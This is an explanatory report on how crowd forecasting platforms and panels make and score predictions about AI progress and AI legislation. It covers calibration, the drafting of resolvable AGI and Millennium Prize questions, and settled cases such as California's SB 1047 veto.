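# Crowd forecasts of AI progress: how they are made, how they are scored and how accurate they have been

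## What a community prediction is and which platforms make them

A crowd forecast of AI progress is a probability, number or date that combines many people's separate judgments about a future event, such as a model passing a certain test by a certain year or a legislature passing a certain law. Several websites collect these judgments from anyone who signs up and publish the combined figure before the outcome is known. One of the most cited on AI is Metaculus, founded by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin. Metaculus calls its combined figure the community prediction, a term that also fits the equivalent figure on other platforms.

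### One question from opening to resolution

A hypothetical question might read, "Will an AI-translated novel reach the longlist of the Lisbon Translation Prize before January 1, 2030?" The resolution criteria, which appear under the headline, are the written rules for deciding the answer. Here they would have to specify how much a human editor may change before the translation no longer counts as the AI's, and who decides this. On Metaculus, any user can propose a question, and moderators pick the best proposals and edit them. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract. Forecasters agree to be judged by the text, and if the background notes on the page conflict with the criteria, the criteria take precedence.

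Suppose the question opens in January 2027. Each forecaster enters a probability between 0.1% and 99.9%, the range Metaculus allows, and can change or withdraw it until the question closes. Metaculus hides the community prediction at first so that the first few entries do not anchor later ones.

Suppose the first three forecasts are 10%, 20% and 60%. Their average is 30% and their median, the middle value, is 20%. If the third forecaster moves to 95%, the average rises to about 42% but the median stays at 20%. Metaculus publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, so one extreme forecast hardly shifts it but a broad change of opinion does. Suppose the prize committee announces in 2028 that it will accept machine translations. Forecasters who follow the news go up to 50% or 60%. Others have forgotten the question and leave their old 15% in place, but those forecasts get less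 weight as new ones arrive. Because the community prediction changes from day to day, a quoted figure means little without its date.

Only the site's administrators can declare the outcome, a step that forecasters call resolution. If a qualifying novel makes the longlist in 2029, the question resolves Yes. If none has by January 2030, it resolves No. If the publisher says that an AI did the whole translation, the credited translator says otherwise, and there is no way to tell who is right, Metaculus resolves the question as Ambiguous because the facts are unclear. If the prize folds in 2028, the facts are clear but an assumption of the question has failed, so Metaculus annuls it. Nobody receives a score for an ambiguous or annulled question, so these questions are left out of any later count of how accurate the crowd was.

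The forecast horizon is the time between a forecast and the outcome it concerns. Forecasts on the same question can have different horizons. If a question resolves in January 2030, a forecast made in January 2027 looks three years ahead, while one made in December 2029 looks a few weeks ahead. A good record on a question that was open for three years may therefore depend heavily on forecasts from the last few months. In this report, a long-horizon forecast is one that looks more than a year ahead.

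### What forecasters gain on each platform

Metaculus users stake nothing. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, they compete for places on yearly accuracy leaderboards, for medals and for cash prizes in tournaments, and many simply enjoy being right or contributing to a public resource. Older discussions of the site mention Metaculus Points, now listed as a legacy score, and a second aggregate, the Metaculus prediction, which weighted forecasters by past performance and pushed the result away from 50%. Metaculus deprecated this aggregate in November 2024, but much of the published evidence on AI questions reports both it and the community prediction.

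In a prediction market, traders buy shares that pay a fixed sum if an outcome happens and nothing if it does not. Kalshi's *Working with Event Contracts* gives the example of a contract that pays $1 on Yes, which has an expected value of 40 cents if the chance of Yes is 40%. Someone who thinks the chance is higher can expect to profit by buying at 40 cents, and the buying pushes the price up. Readers can therefore treat the price as a rough probability. How well this works for a question that will not pay out for years depends on traders' incentives.

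Traders on Manifold bet with a play currency called mana. Every new user starts with 1,000 mana and nobody can convert it to cash, so traders play for reputation and a sense of progress. Anyone can open a market on anything, and the person who opened it normally decides how it resolves. Moderators step in only in exceptional cases. As a result, Manifold has AI questions that no other platform would host, including subjective ones, but two markets with nearly the same title can follow different standards. In a March 2025 letter to investors, Manifold wrote that it had dropped its sweepstakes and planned to become the leading platform for AI forecasting.

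People trade with real money on Polymarket and Kalshi. Kalshi is an exchange overseen by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, and its contracts trade between 1 and 99 cents, according to Sports Illustrated's *What Is Kalshi?*. Polymarket settles trades on a blockchain. On most of its markets, someone proposes the outcome and posts a bond, others have a period to dispute it, and an outside system called UMA rules on any dispute. *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026) put the two companies' combined monthly volume at $0.8 billion in July 2024, $26 billion in May 2026 and $53 billion in July 2026. Sports drove most of the recent growth, so these totals don't show how much money is traded on any given AI question.

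Recruited panels differ from open crowds in that an organiser chooses who takes part, and the resulting figure describes the views of that group. The model for many of them is the Good Judgment Project, one of five teams in a forecasting tournament launched in 2011 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Over four years, thousands of volunteers answered about 500 questions. Entrepreneur's *Meet the Elite Team of Superforecasters* (2021) says that IARPA eliminated teams that missed its accuracy benchmarks, and that after two years only Good Judgment, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, was left. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), by the project's own researchers, reports that its best algorithms for combining forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of all daily forecasts.

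The term superforecaster also comes from that tournament and means a person selected for an exceptional record in earlier tournaments. Good Judgment gave the title to its top 2% of forecasters. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that superforecasters typically stayed in that group from year to year, which is hard to explain by luck. They earned the title by forecasting subjects such as oil prices, clashes between China and Japan and the fall of governments. Two Forecasting Research Institute panels offer evidence on whether their skill carries over to AI. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 brought together 169 experts and superforecasters. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has put AI questions to experts and superforecasters repeatedly since 2025.

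Some programmes fall between the open crowd and the panel. Hypermind, a French company, runs forecasting contests with prize money for clients. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, now closed but archived, took forecasts on 409 questions from 3,433 analysts, subject experts and members of the public. Ordinary users could win awards. RAND also recruited the more accurate and active users as "Pro Forecasters" and paid them a monthly rate for ten hours of forecasting.

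### Binary, numeric and date questions

The question about the Lisbon prize is binary, meaning it has two possible answers. A numeric question is about a quantity, such as the highest score any AI will have reached on a named test by the end of 2028, and a date question is about when something will happen. For numeric and date questions, a Metaculus forecaster draws a curve over the possible answers that is higher where the answer seems more likely. The range shown on the page often has an open end, so forecasters can put some probability beyond it. For example, a Metaculus question on when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would fly resolved as later than March 29, 2022, the last date in its range.

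A date forecast contains a series of binary forecasts, because adding up the curve from the left to any given day gives the probability that the event will have happened before then. Suppose a companion question, "When will an AI-translated novel first reach the longlist?", opens in January 2027 with a scale running to 2040, and the crowd's curve adds up as follows.

| Date | Probability that it has happened before then | Probability added since the row above |
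|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2028 | 5% | 5% |
| January 1, 2029 | 15% | 10% |
| January 1, 2030 | 30% | 15% |
| January 1, 2031 | 42% | 12% |
| January 1, 2032 | 50% | 8% |
| January 1, 2040 | 80% | 30% |

The last 20% lies beyond the scale and covers both "after 2040" and "never". A newspaper would probably report the median, saying that forecasters expect the event in 2032. The same curve gives a 30% chance that it comes before 2030, which may matter more to a publisher or a translators' union. The curve also shows how the forecast should change if the event doesn't happen. Seen from 2027, the chance that it happens in 2030 is 12%. If it still hasn't happened when 2030 begins, 70% of the original probability remains, so the chance for that year rises to 12 out of 70, or about 17%, even if nobody has learned anything else.

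The 30% in the table and the community prediction on the binary question should agree, since both concern the same event and deadline, but nothing forces them to. Different people may have answered the two questions, or answered them in different months. Metaculus does not make community predictions sum to 100% even for mutually exclusive outcomes grouped on one page.

### Calibration, and why it is not enough

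A single outcome can hardly show that a probability was wrong, because an event with a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten. The usual check is to compare many forecasts with what happened. If a forecaster gives each of ten events a 70% chance and about seven happen, the forecaster is calibrated at that level, meaning that the stated probability matches the frequency. If only four happen, the forecasts look too high. Metaculus claims that events its community prediction rates 70% likely happen roughly 70% of the time.

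Ten events make a weak test, however. Even if 70% is the right probability for each event and the events are independent, exactly seven will happen only about 27% of the time. Fewer than six or more than eight will happen about 30% of the time.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be almost useless. For example, two forecasters might each answer 80 questions about whether a newly released model will top a certain leaderboard within a month, with one question per model. Of the 80 models, 24 (30%) do. The first forecaster knows that this is also the historical rate and answers 30% every time. The second answers 90% for 20 of the models, of which 18 succeed, and 10% for the other 60, of which 6 succeed. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first forecaster's answers don't show which models are more likely to succeed, and anyone who knew the historical rate could have given them.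 The second forecaster can tell the likely successes from the likely failures, an ability statisticians call discrimination.

Even a good forecaster can show low discrimination, because some questions are close to 50/50 given the information anyone has. Metaculus staff noted in a 2023 analysis that if the questions are uncertain enough, a perfectly calibrated forecaster can score about the same as someone who answers 50% to everything. A poor score on AI questions could therefore come from bad forecasting or from hard questions, and checking calibration alone isn't enough to tell which.

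### Who uses the numbers, and why AI is a hard subject

One of Metaculus's most cited questions is when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most intellectual work, will arrive. News articles regularly quote the forecast. Some organizations also use forecasts to help make decisions. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2025) collected separate forecasts from 25 of Good Judgment's superforecasters and from Metaculus users, along with forecasts from outside experts, to judge how far the United States would cut health aid. A Metaculus tournament on Chinese AI chips supports research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, with questions such as whether a Chinese firm will order large numbers of American chips.

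AI is a difficult subject for crowd forecasting, partly because its terms shift. Two AGI questions can have quite different criteria, and a test that seemed to capture general ability when the question was written may look narrow by the time a model passes it. Metaculus warns that good questions get harder to write the further ahead they look. Known outcomes are also scarce. The 2023 analysis by Metaculus staff covered every resolved AI question on the site, which included only 64 binary questions and 88 numeric or date questions. For the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* could assess only 38 of 172 questions across all subjects, and the next batch does not resolve until 2030.

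The other problem is that the outcomes of many AI questions are correlated. The supply of advanced chips affects how large a model companies can train, which affects test scores, revenue and perhaps how urgently legislators act. A crowd that misjudges chip supply will tend to be wrong about all of these, and the Metaculus staff noted that a mistake about such a driver can carry through to forecasts of AGI. A crowd's record on thirty related questions may therefore reflect a single error or a single lucky guess.

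## Writing an AI milestone question that can be settled years later

In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich published nine predictions for the next twelve months in the *State of AI Report*, an annual survey of the field. The last one was "AGI 2027". Benaich also grades the previous year's list each autumn, and in 2026 he counted two predictions right, five partly right and three wrong. The AGI prediction will be harder to grade. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) points out that it came without a definition of AGI. The deadline is also unclear, because the twelve months end in October 2027 but "2027" could mean any time up to the end of December.

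The writer of an AI milestone question has to decide in advance what evidence will count, so that other people can settle the question years later. Most writers choose a score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems), a prize, an expert's verdict, or a list of tests that a single system must pass.

### Benchmarks, prizes, judges and lists

A question about whether a benchmark score will reach a threshold leaves less to argue about, because someone else publishes the score. But the score depends on the test setup as well as on the model. The nonprofit ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, which measures how well AI systems cope with unfamiliar game-like environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives the model 62.7% with the Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and this one lets the model carry forward notes that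 it chooses to keep. The same model scored 99% with a different harness, according to an ARC Prize post that Marcus (2026) reproduces in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. A moderator could therefore have defended either answer to a question about whether any AI would reach 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of that month, unless the criteria named a harness.

Benchmarks also become less useful over time. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, was for a time the usual measure of coding ability, but in February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A model that has memorised answers can cross a question's threshold without the skill the writer had in mind, and if the grading software rejects correct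 work, even a perfect programmer may be unable to reach a 98% threshold. Once developers stop publishing scores on a test, the "highest reported score" stays the same, whatever newer models can do.

Even a benchmark without known faults can leave little room to measure progress once scores approach the maximum. Around July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the best score on ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, to be 96.5% before 2027, with the middle half of their probability between 94.4% and 98.3%. The exact score within that range matters little for understanding AI.

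A question writer can rely on a prize's existing judges and rules, but the question then depends on the organiser continuing to run the prize. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest for human-like chatbots, last ran in 2019. Metaculus still opened *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* in September 2021, with a closing date in March 2025. Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous after 33 days, when it had five forecasters.

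An expert can look past a badly written clause and judge whether the thing the writer cared about has happened, but choosing the expert is difficult. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* required agreement by "industry experts", and one potential trader refused those terms, saying that industry experts are biased. Naming the judges avoids that argument, but then everyone has to wait for them to decide. In the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, traders disagreed about whether a new model could earn its medal on a contest that had already taken place, since some clauses specified "before the IMO". The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky were the judges, and one trader hoped that either of them would make an unambiguous statement. A judge can also leave the site, as the creator of Manifold's *Will we get AGI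 before 2026?* did by deleting the account, and traders then had to discuss which other market's criteria to borrow.

Requiring AI to pass several tests guards against a question being settled by a narrow system that excels at only one. But the question then resolves only when the last test is passed, so a single neglected test can delay it. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of passing each of four tests by some deadline. If the results are independent, the chance of passing all four is only 41%. Progress on one test usually goes with progress on the others, so the real figure would probably lie between 41% and 80%.

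### The two AGI questions on Metaculus

Metaculus has two well-known date questions built on such lists. One is about the first "weakly general AI system". The other, *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised*, which Matthew Barnett opened in August 2020, sets harder tests. Both require a single system, rather than a bundle of specialised programs, to pass all four tests. The system must be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on the exam problems.

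*How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* describes the four tests on the weaker list as tasks that a typical college-educated person can easily complete. In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, counted three of them as passed, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026).

| Question | Test | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner silver prize, by convincing judges that the human is the machine | The contest no longer runs; Mollick counts GPT-4.5 as having passed an equivalent |
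| Weakly general AI | Score 90% on a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a multiple-choice test that requires knowledge about the world | Mollick credits GPT-3 |
| Weakly general AI | Reach the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Mollick credits GPT-4 with the score; outsiders cannot check the training data |
| Weakly general AI | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Still outstanding in February |
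| First general AI | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio files, against judges who try to unmask the machine | Someone has to stage it |
| First general AI | Control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions | Someone has to stage it |
| First general AI | Average 90% on a question set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that covers many fields | Leading models had passed this by 2024 |
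| First general AI | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS coding benchmark at the first attempt | Developers now prefer harder coding tests and seldom report a score |

As of about July 2026, neither question had resolved. The median forecasts on Metaculus were September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for the harder question, with more than 1,800 forecasters on each.

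Mollick's count overstates how close the weaker list is to complete, because he credits three different models and the criteria require a single one. That probably matters little now, since later models do better than GPT-3 and GPT-4 on both exams. The SAT condition is a bigger problem, because a model trained on much of the public internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, and its developers have little reason to publish a full list of its training data. On a strict reading, a model with a perfect score might not qualify.

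The Turing test has become harder to pass in one respect as developers have made their models safer. Metaculus administrators had to infer what the silver prize would have required from old transcripts, in which judges asked the chatbots Winograd schema questions. A judge today could more simply ask how to make a chemical weapon and identify the model by its refusal. A model could therefore have every ability the test was meant to measure and still fail. A trader on Manifold objected to a similar market on these grounds, pointing out that someone would have to run the test and someone would have to build a frontier model without the usual constraints against appearing human.

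A system could therefore do all the world's office work and leave Barnett's question open, because nobody had connected it to robot arms and tested it on a model car. A system might also pass all the tests, most of which are short, and still be unable to keep track of a project that takes a month. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, the creator will decide whether the system that resolves Barnett's question deserves to be called AGI. Traders put the chance that the creator will decide it doesn't at 76%, but only seven people had traded.

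Barnett's rules also allow the question to resolve without a demonstration. According to the version reproduced in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, developers can make a "confident credible statement" that their system meets the criteria, or the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author can decide by majority vote. The answer is then the date on which the system and its capabilities first became public, so a vote in 2029 could give an answer of 2027.

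A developer's statement could settle the question without anyone having to run the model car test, but the statement has to address the criteria. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. That remark doesn't settle the question, because it makes no claim about any of the four tests. About a dozen Metaculus questions count from the arrival of AGI, such as one on the share of Americans in work five years afterwards. If any of them take their starting date from these criteria, a resolution that comes years early or late will give them the wrong starting date.

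### Three ways to ask about a Millennium Prize Problem

Questions about mathematics ought to be easier to settle, since a proof is either right or wrong. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. One is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly and follows the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity, meaning its speed grows without bound within a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can.

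OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of about 10,000 AI agents that reached the solution 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and to verify it. A question about this event could resolve when the proof is produced, when mathematicians accept it or when the prize is awarded, and the choice changes the resolution date by years.

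A question that depends only on the proof is settled soonest. As The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes, anyone can run the Lean check, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the problem in the question, so the criteria should cite Clay's official description, which contains four statements. Under A and B, smooth flow never breaks down, and under C and D, it can. OpenAI's system established C and D. A question on whether AI would "prove Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness" would therefore resolve No, while one on whether AI would "resolve the Navier–Stokes problem" would resolve Yes. The proof also applies a smooth outside force to the fluid. Statement C allows this, but a forecaster who had assumed there would be no outside force might consider the resolution unfair.

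Acceptance by experts comes in degrees and has no obvious date. Two days after the announcement, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the solution a milestone in the history of mathematics, but said the problem "may finally have been resolved". Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) noted that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, but added a proviso about further scrutiny. A moderator could hardly have resolved a question on "general acceptance" that week, although the computer-checked proof was already public.

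The prize takes much longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solution to be published in a refereed journal of worldwide repute, or in another outlet that the institute approves. At least two years must then pass, and the solution must have gained general acceptance. The institute then decides whether to study it in detail and, if so, appoints a committee of at least three people and waits for their report. If a journal had published OpenAI's proof on the day of the announcement, the earliest possible award would have been in September 2028. The institute may decide to award nothing, and it doesn't have to explain why. Its rules provide for awards to a person or to several solvers, but not to an AI.

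OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize, but that may matter little because the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts no direct submissions. A bigger risk for a question that depends on the prize is that OpenAI never sends the paper to a journal, in which case the two-year wait after publication may never begin.

| What the question waits for | When Navier–Stokes settles it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
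| A published proof that Lean accepts | September 8, 2026 | The statement in Lean differs from the one the writer had in mind |
| General acceptance by mathematicians | No fixed date | A moderator has to judge the opinion of a whole profession |
| The award of the Clay prize | September 2028 at the earliest | The institute never makes an award |

Manifold's *Will an AI System Solve One of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems* had a deadline of June 2025 and resolved No on July 1. Its description listed "the Diophantine Equation" among the six open problems and left out P versus NP, a question about the limits of efficient computation. The error didn't affect the result, but if an AI had settled P versus NP in time, the question should have resolved Yes according to its title and No according to its description.

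Broad answer ranges are an easy way to protect a question against vague criteria. Manifold's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* depends on a "formally accepted proof", which could mean one accepted by Lean, a journal or the Clay institute. But one of the answer options covers 2025 to 2029, so all three readings give the same answer for a proof found in that period, unless the journal or the institute takes until 2030 to accept it.

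Manifold's *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?* has the opposite weakness, because it is tied to one team. Traders could correctly predict that AI would solve the problem in time and still lose, because OpenAI solved it instead.

Any question about whether "AI" solved a problem also needs a rule on human help. OpenAI's staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, moved agents to Navier–Stokes once it looked promising, and passed useful ideas between groups. This would count as a Yes if the criterion were "an AI finds the proof", but arguably as a No if it added "without human help". A criterion that used the word "independently" would be even harder to judge. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) describes a complaint by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been using OpenAI's tools for a related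 problem and could not get a clear answer on whether the company had trained its model on those sessions. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents never saw the work, but that it cannot rule out that de-identified data from it helped improve its models.

### Milestones nobody attempts and questions nobody resolves

Forecasters can easily overlook whether anyone has a reason to demonstrate a milestone. A famous problem attracts people who want to solve it, but an AI company has much less to gain from beating a 1984 Atari game. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) sets a limit of 30 minutes of play. At one point the crowd's median was October 2025, and it put only 0.6% on a date after 2034. The median later slipped to April 2026. A 0.6% chance may be reasonable if the question is whether AI will be able to learn the game that fast, but it leaves almost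 no room for the possibility that nobody will bother to demonstrate it.

Early AI questions on Metaculus also depended on whether people took the steps needed to settle them. One benchmark score improved less than forecasters expected, apparently because nobody had tried to raise it. Another question had a system that met the technical specification, but nobody submitted the result to a journal, which the criteria also required. One remedy is to ask what a system is *capable* of, as Manifold does in a market on the year in which an AI will exist that could pass a high-quality Turing test. This removes the need to run the test, but someone must still judge whether the AI would have passed. The other remedy is to arrange the test in advance.

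Once the facts are known, someone still has to apply the criteria, and this can take a long time. In 2021 someone who had written many of the unresolved AI questions on Metaculus planned to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within a few weeks, but eighteen months later had still not done so. Such backlogs affect how accurate the crowd appears. At that time, there were five AI date questions that forecasters had given at least a 75% chance of resolving by then. Two had resolved, and commenters argued that a third should have. Two out of five looks like overconfidence, but counting the third would make the evidence for it much weaker. Even questions with many forecasters can be left waiting. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* had 791 forecasters, and in December 2024 it was closed to new forecasts but had not yet been resolved.

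Delays in resolving questions probably also skew the record, since moderators can resolve clear outcomes quickly and tend to put off unclear ones. Moderators can annul an unclear question, but then a forecaster who correctly expected a benchmark to fall out of use gets no credit. If the criteria don't list the grounds for annulment, forecasters also have to guess how a moderator will treat an unclear case.

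### Rewriting "AGI 2027"

A better version of Benaich's prediction must first define AGI. Lee contrasts the prediction with the LEAP survey's definition, under which AGI surpasses the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost. Forecasters can reason about that definition, but a moderator would have nowhere to look up whether it had been met. The version below adds a way to measure it, a hypothetical test called the Porto Work Trial that an independent group has a contract to run.

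| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Headline | Will one AI system outperform top professionals on at least 90 of the 100 assignments in the Porto Work Trial? |
| Criteria | The organisers draw 100 assignments at random from a sealed collection that covers 50 office occupations. For each one, three graders compare the system's work with that of a person in the top tenth of the occupation, without knowing which is which. The system wins if at least two graders prefer its work and it cost no more than five times as much. Nobody may help the system once an assignment has begun. |
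| Date | The system must be available to paying customers by December 31, 2027. Forecasting closes that day, and the trial takes place in January 2028. |
| Source | The organisers' published report, which gives the best result among the systems they tested. |
| Fallback source | If no report is out by June 30, 2028, a second laboratory, which the question names, runs the trial under the same rules. |
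| Annulment | Metaculus annuls the question if neither group has published by December 31, 2028, or if either group finds that more than five of the assignments became public before the trial. It does not annul the question because a developer objects to the test or because graders disagree. |

The organisers can buy access to a system, so the result doesn't depend on its developer's cooperation. Models are unlikely to have been trained on the assignments, because these are sealed, whereas nobody outside the company can check whether a model was trained on the test questions in the SAT condition. Few forecasting questions are set up this way, mainly because the contract costs money.

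Luck can still affect whether a system reaches the threshold. A system that would win on exactly 90% of all such work has about a 58% chance of winning at least 90 of 100 random assignments, and one that would win on only 85% has about a 10% chance. Using more assignments would reduce this error but cost more.

The question is also narrower than "AGI 2027". Someone who thinks that AGI must be able to run a laboratory or repair a boiler won't accept the trial as a test of it. It is better to put those tasks in separate questions, each with its own source and deadline, because adding them to the criteria could delay the question's resolution for years if nobody tested one of them.

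## Forecasting AI laws and other policy events

Most questions about AI laws don't need a special test to resolve them, because governments publish a record of what they enact. In September 2025, for example, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, a law on transparency from the developers of the most advanced models. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), was enough to settle any question about whether he would sign it.

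Policy questions also depend on legislative deadlines. California's legislature had until August 31, 2024 to pass SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill on the safety of the largest models, and Newsom then had until September 30 to sign or veto it. Missing a procedural step can make a bill less likely to become law that year even if nobody has changed their mind about it. In 2026 the US Senate's majority leader skipped a step needed to bring a cryptocurrency bill to the floor. The Defiant's *Traders Push CLARITY Act Odds Into 2027 After Thune Skips Cloture Filing* (2026) reported that Kalshi's contract on such a bill becoming law before January 2027 fell from 30 to 22 cents, while the contract with a deadline a year later rose slightly.

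Late in the process, one person, such as a governor, may decide the result, and combining hundreds of forecasts can't reveal a decision that person has told nobody about. While California's SB 1047 was still being amended, Zvi wrote in *AI #78* that the outcome would depend on Governor Newsom, since the legislature never overrides a veto. The last override was in 1979, according to LAist's *Gavin Newsom vetoed 1 of every 5 bills in front of him* (2024).

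### From a base rate to a forecast

Forecasters can start from a base rate, the frequency with which similar events have happened before. For a bill, the base rate depends heavily on how far the bill has advanced. In July 2025, a tracker run by the International Association of Privacy Professionals listed 56 state bills that would regulate AI across the private sector. According to the Consumer Federation of America, 6 of them, or 11%, had passed. By contrast, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed 86% of the 6,641 bills that reached his desk from 2019 to 2025, according to *How Many Bills Has Governor Newsom Considered?* (Micheli, 2025).

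Newsom vetoed 619 of 4,518 bills (13.7%) from 2019 to 2023, according to Micheli's figures, and the yearly rate varied between 8% and 17%. Forecasters could have used these figures when considering SB 1047 in September 2024, yet traders at first put the chance of a veto at about 50%.

In an online discussion, *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, several forecasters explained why their estimates were so far from the base rate. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, had denounced the bill, which was very unusual for a state matter. Newsom seemed to have presidential ambitions and good reason not to anger large technology companies. An unusual number of Democratic legislators had also voted against the bill or not voted. One trader put the chance of a veto at 80% and another at about 60%.

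An example shows how strong this evidence would have to be. At the same veto rate, Newsom would veto 137 of 1,000 bills and sign 863. If a fight as fierce as the one over SB 1047 broke out over 20% of the bills he vetoed but only 2% of the bills he signed, there would be such fights over about 27 vetoed bills and 17 signed ones. A bill that provoked such a fight would therefore have a 61% chance of a veto.

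The 20% and 2% are guesses, and the result depends on the ratio between them, here 10 to 1. A forecast of 50% needs a ratio of about 6 to 1, and a forecast of 77% needs about 21 to 1. The result also depends on which years are used for the veto rate. With a ratio of 10 to 1, the lowest yearly rate, 8%, gives about a 47% chance of a veto, and the highest, 17%, gives about 67%. Forecasters can also overshoot by counting the same evidence several times. Pelosi's statement, the lobbying and the Democratic votes were all parts of one fight, and legislators may have voted No because of the lobbying. Treating the three as independent signs, each with a ratio of 5 to 1, would raise the forecast to 95%.

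### Four settled cases

The forecasts for the two California bills below come from Manifold. The forecasts about Congress come from Sentinel, a group that publishes forecasts in a weekly review of global risks, and from the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

| Event | Probability before the outcome | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | About 50% early in the decision period, 77% on September 20, 2024 | Vetoed on September 29, 2024 |
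| California enacts an AI safety bill in 2025 | 47% in June 2025 | Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025 |
| Congress passes some form of moratorium on state AI regulation in its 2025 budget bill | 63% at the end of June 2025 | The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1, 2025 |
| Congress enacts a law regulating AI systems in 2025 | 1% in July and 1% in early December 2025 | No such law |

On September 17, 2024, Newsom said he had not decided on SB 1047, according to *California's AI Safety Bill faces political obstacles* (2024). Three days later, the probabilities on Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* were 77% for a veto, 17% for a signature and 6% for the bill becoming law without either. The 6% looks too high, because Newsom had apparently not let any of the 4,518 bills in Micheli's figures become law that way. The signed and vetoed bills in those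 figures add up to the total in every year.

The 77% may also have been higher than what traders believed. The trader who put the chance of a veto at 60% described a position on Manifold as largely "an emotional hedge", a bet that would pay out as consolation if the bill was vetoed. Without that motive, the trader would have bet much less in the same direction. If many of a bill's supporters hedge like this, the market's probability of a veto rises without any new information.

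Polymarket kept its SB 1047 market open until September 30 in case the legislature overrode the veto. In the last trades listed on Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trades, No sold for 99.8 or 99.9 cents. Those traders had probably already read about the outcome, so their prices are not evidence of good forecasting.

The 47% for 2025 is harder to interpret, because in June the legislature had not yet passed SB 53. Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* therefore combined two uncertainties, whether a bill would reach Newsom and whether he would sign it. Separate questions would have shown what its dozen or so traders thought about each. If they assumed his usual 86% rate of signing, they gave the legislature about a 55% chance of passing a bill. If they thought he was again equally likely to sign or veto, they gave the legislature a 94% chance.

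The clearest miss was on a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban. Many insiders expected the Senate parliamentarian, who rules on whether a provision belongs in a budget bill, to reject it. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* describes their shock when she let it stay. At the end of June, Sentinel's *Iran ceasefire holding, AI regulation moratorium watered down, US executive power unhobbled* (2025) gave a 63% chance (range 50% to 85%) that some form of moratorium would pass. Almost immediately afterwards, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, as Inside Privacy reported.

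The base rates conflicted. A reader of Sentinel's review put the success rate of amendments in such marathon voting sessions at 8% to 25%, which favoured the moratorium, though the reader thought this amendment was likelier to pass than most. But Congress had almost never overridden state laws without replacing them with a federal rule, which favoured removal. A count of senators was more useful than either base rate. If every Democrat voted to remove the moratorium, four Republicans would be enough, and Obsolete named five who had reportedly signed a letter against it or voiced concerns. Opponents still feared that the Senate's leaders would put it back in a final amendment, so the 63% forecast was not absurd, despite the lopsided vote.

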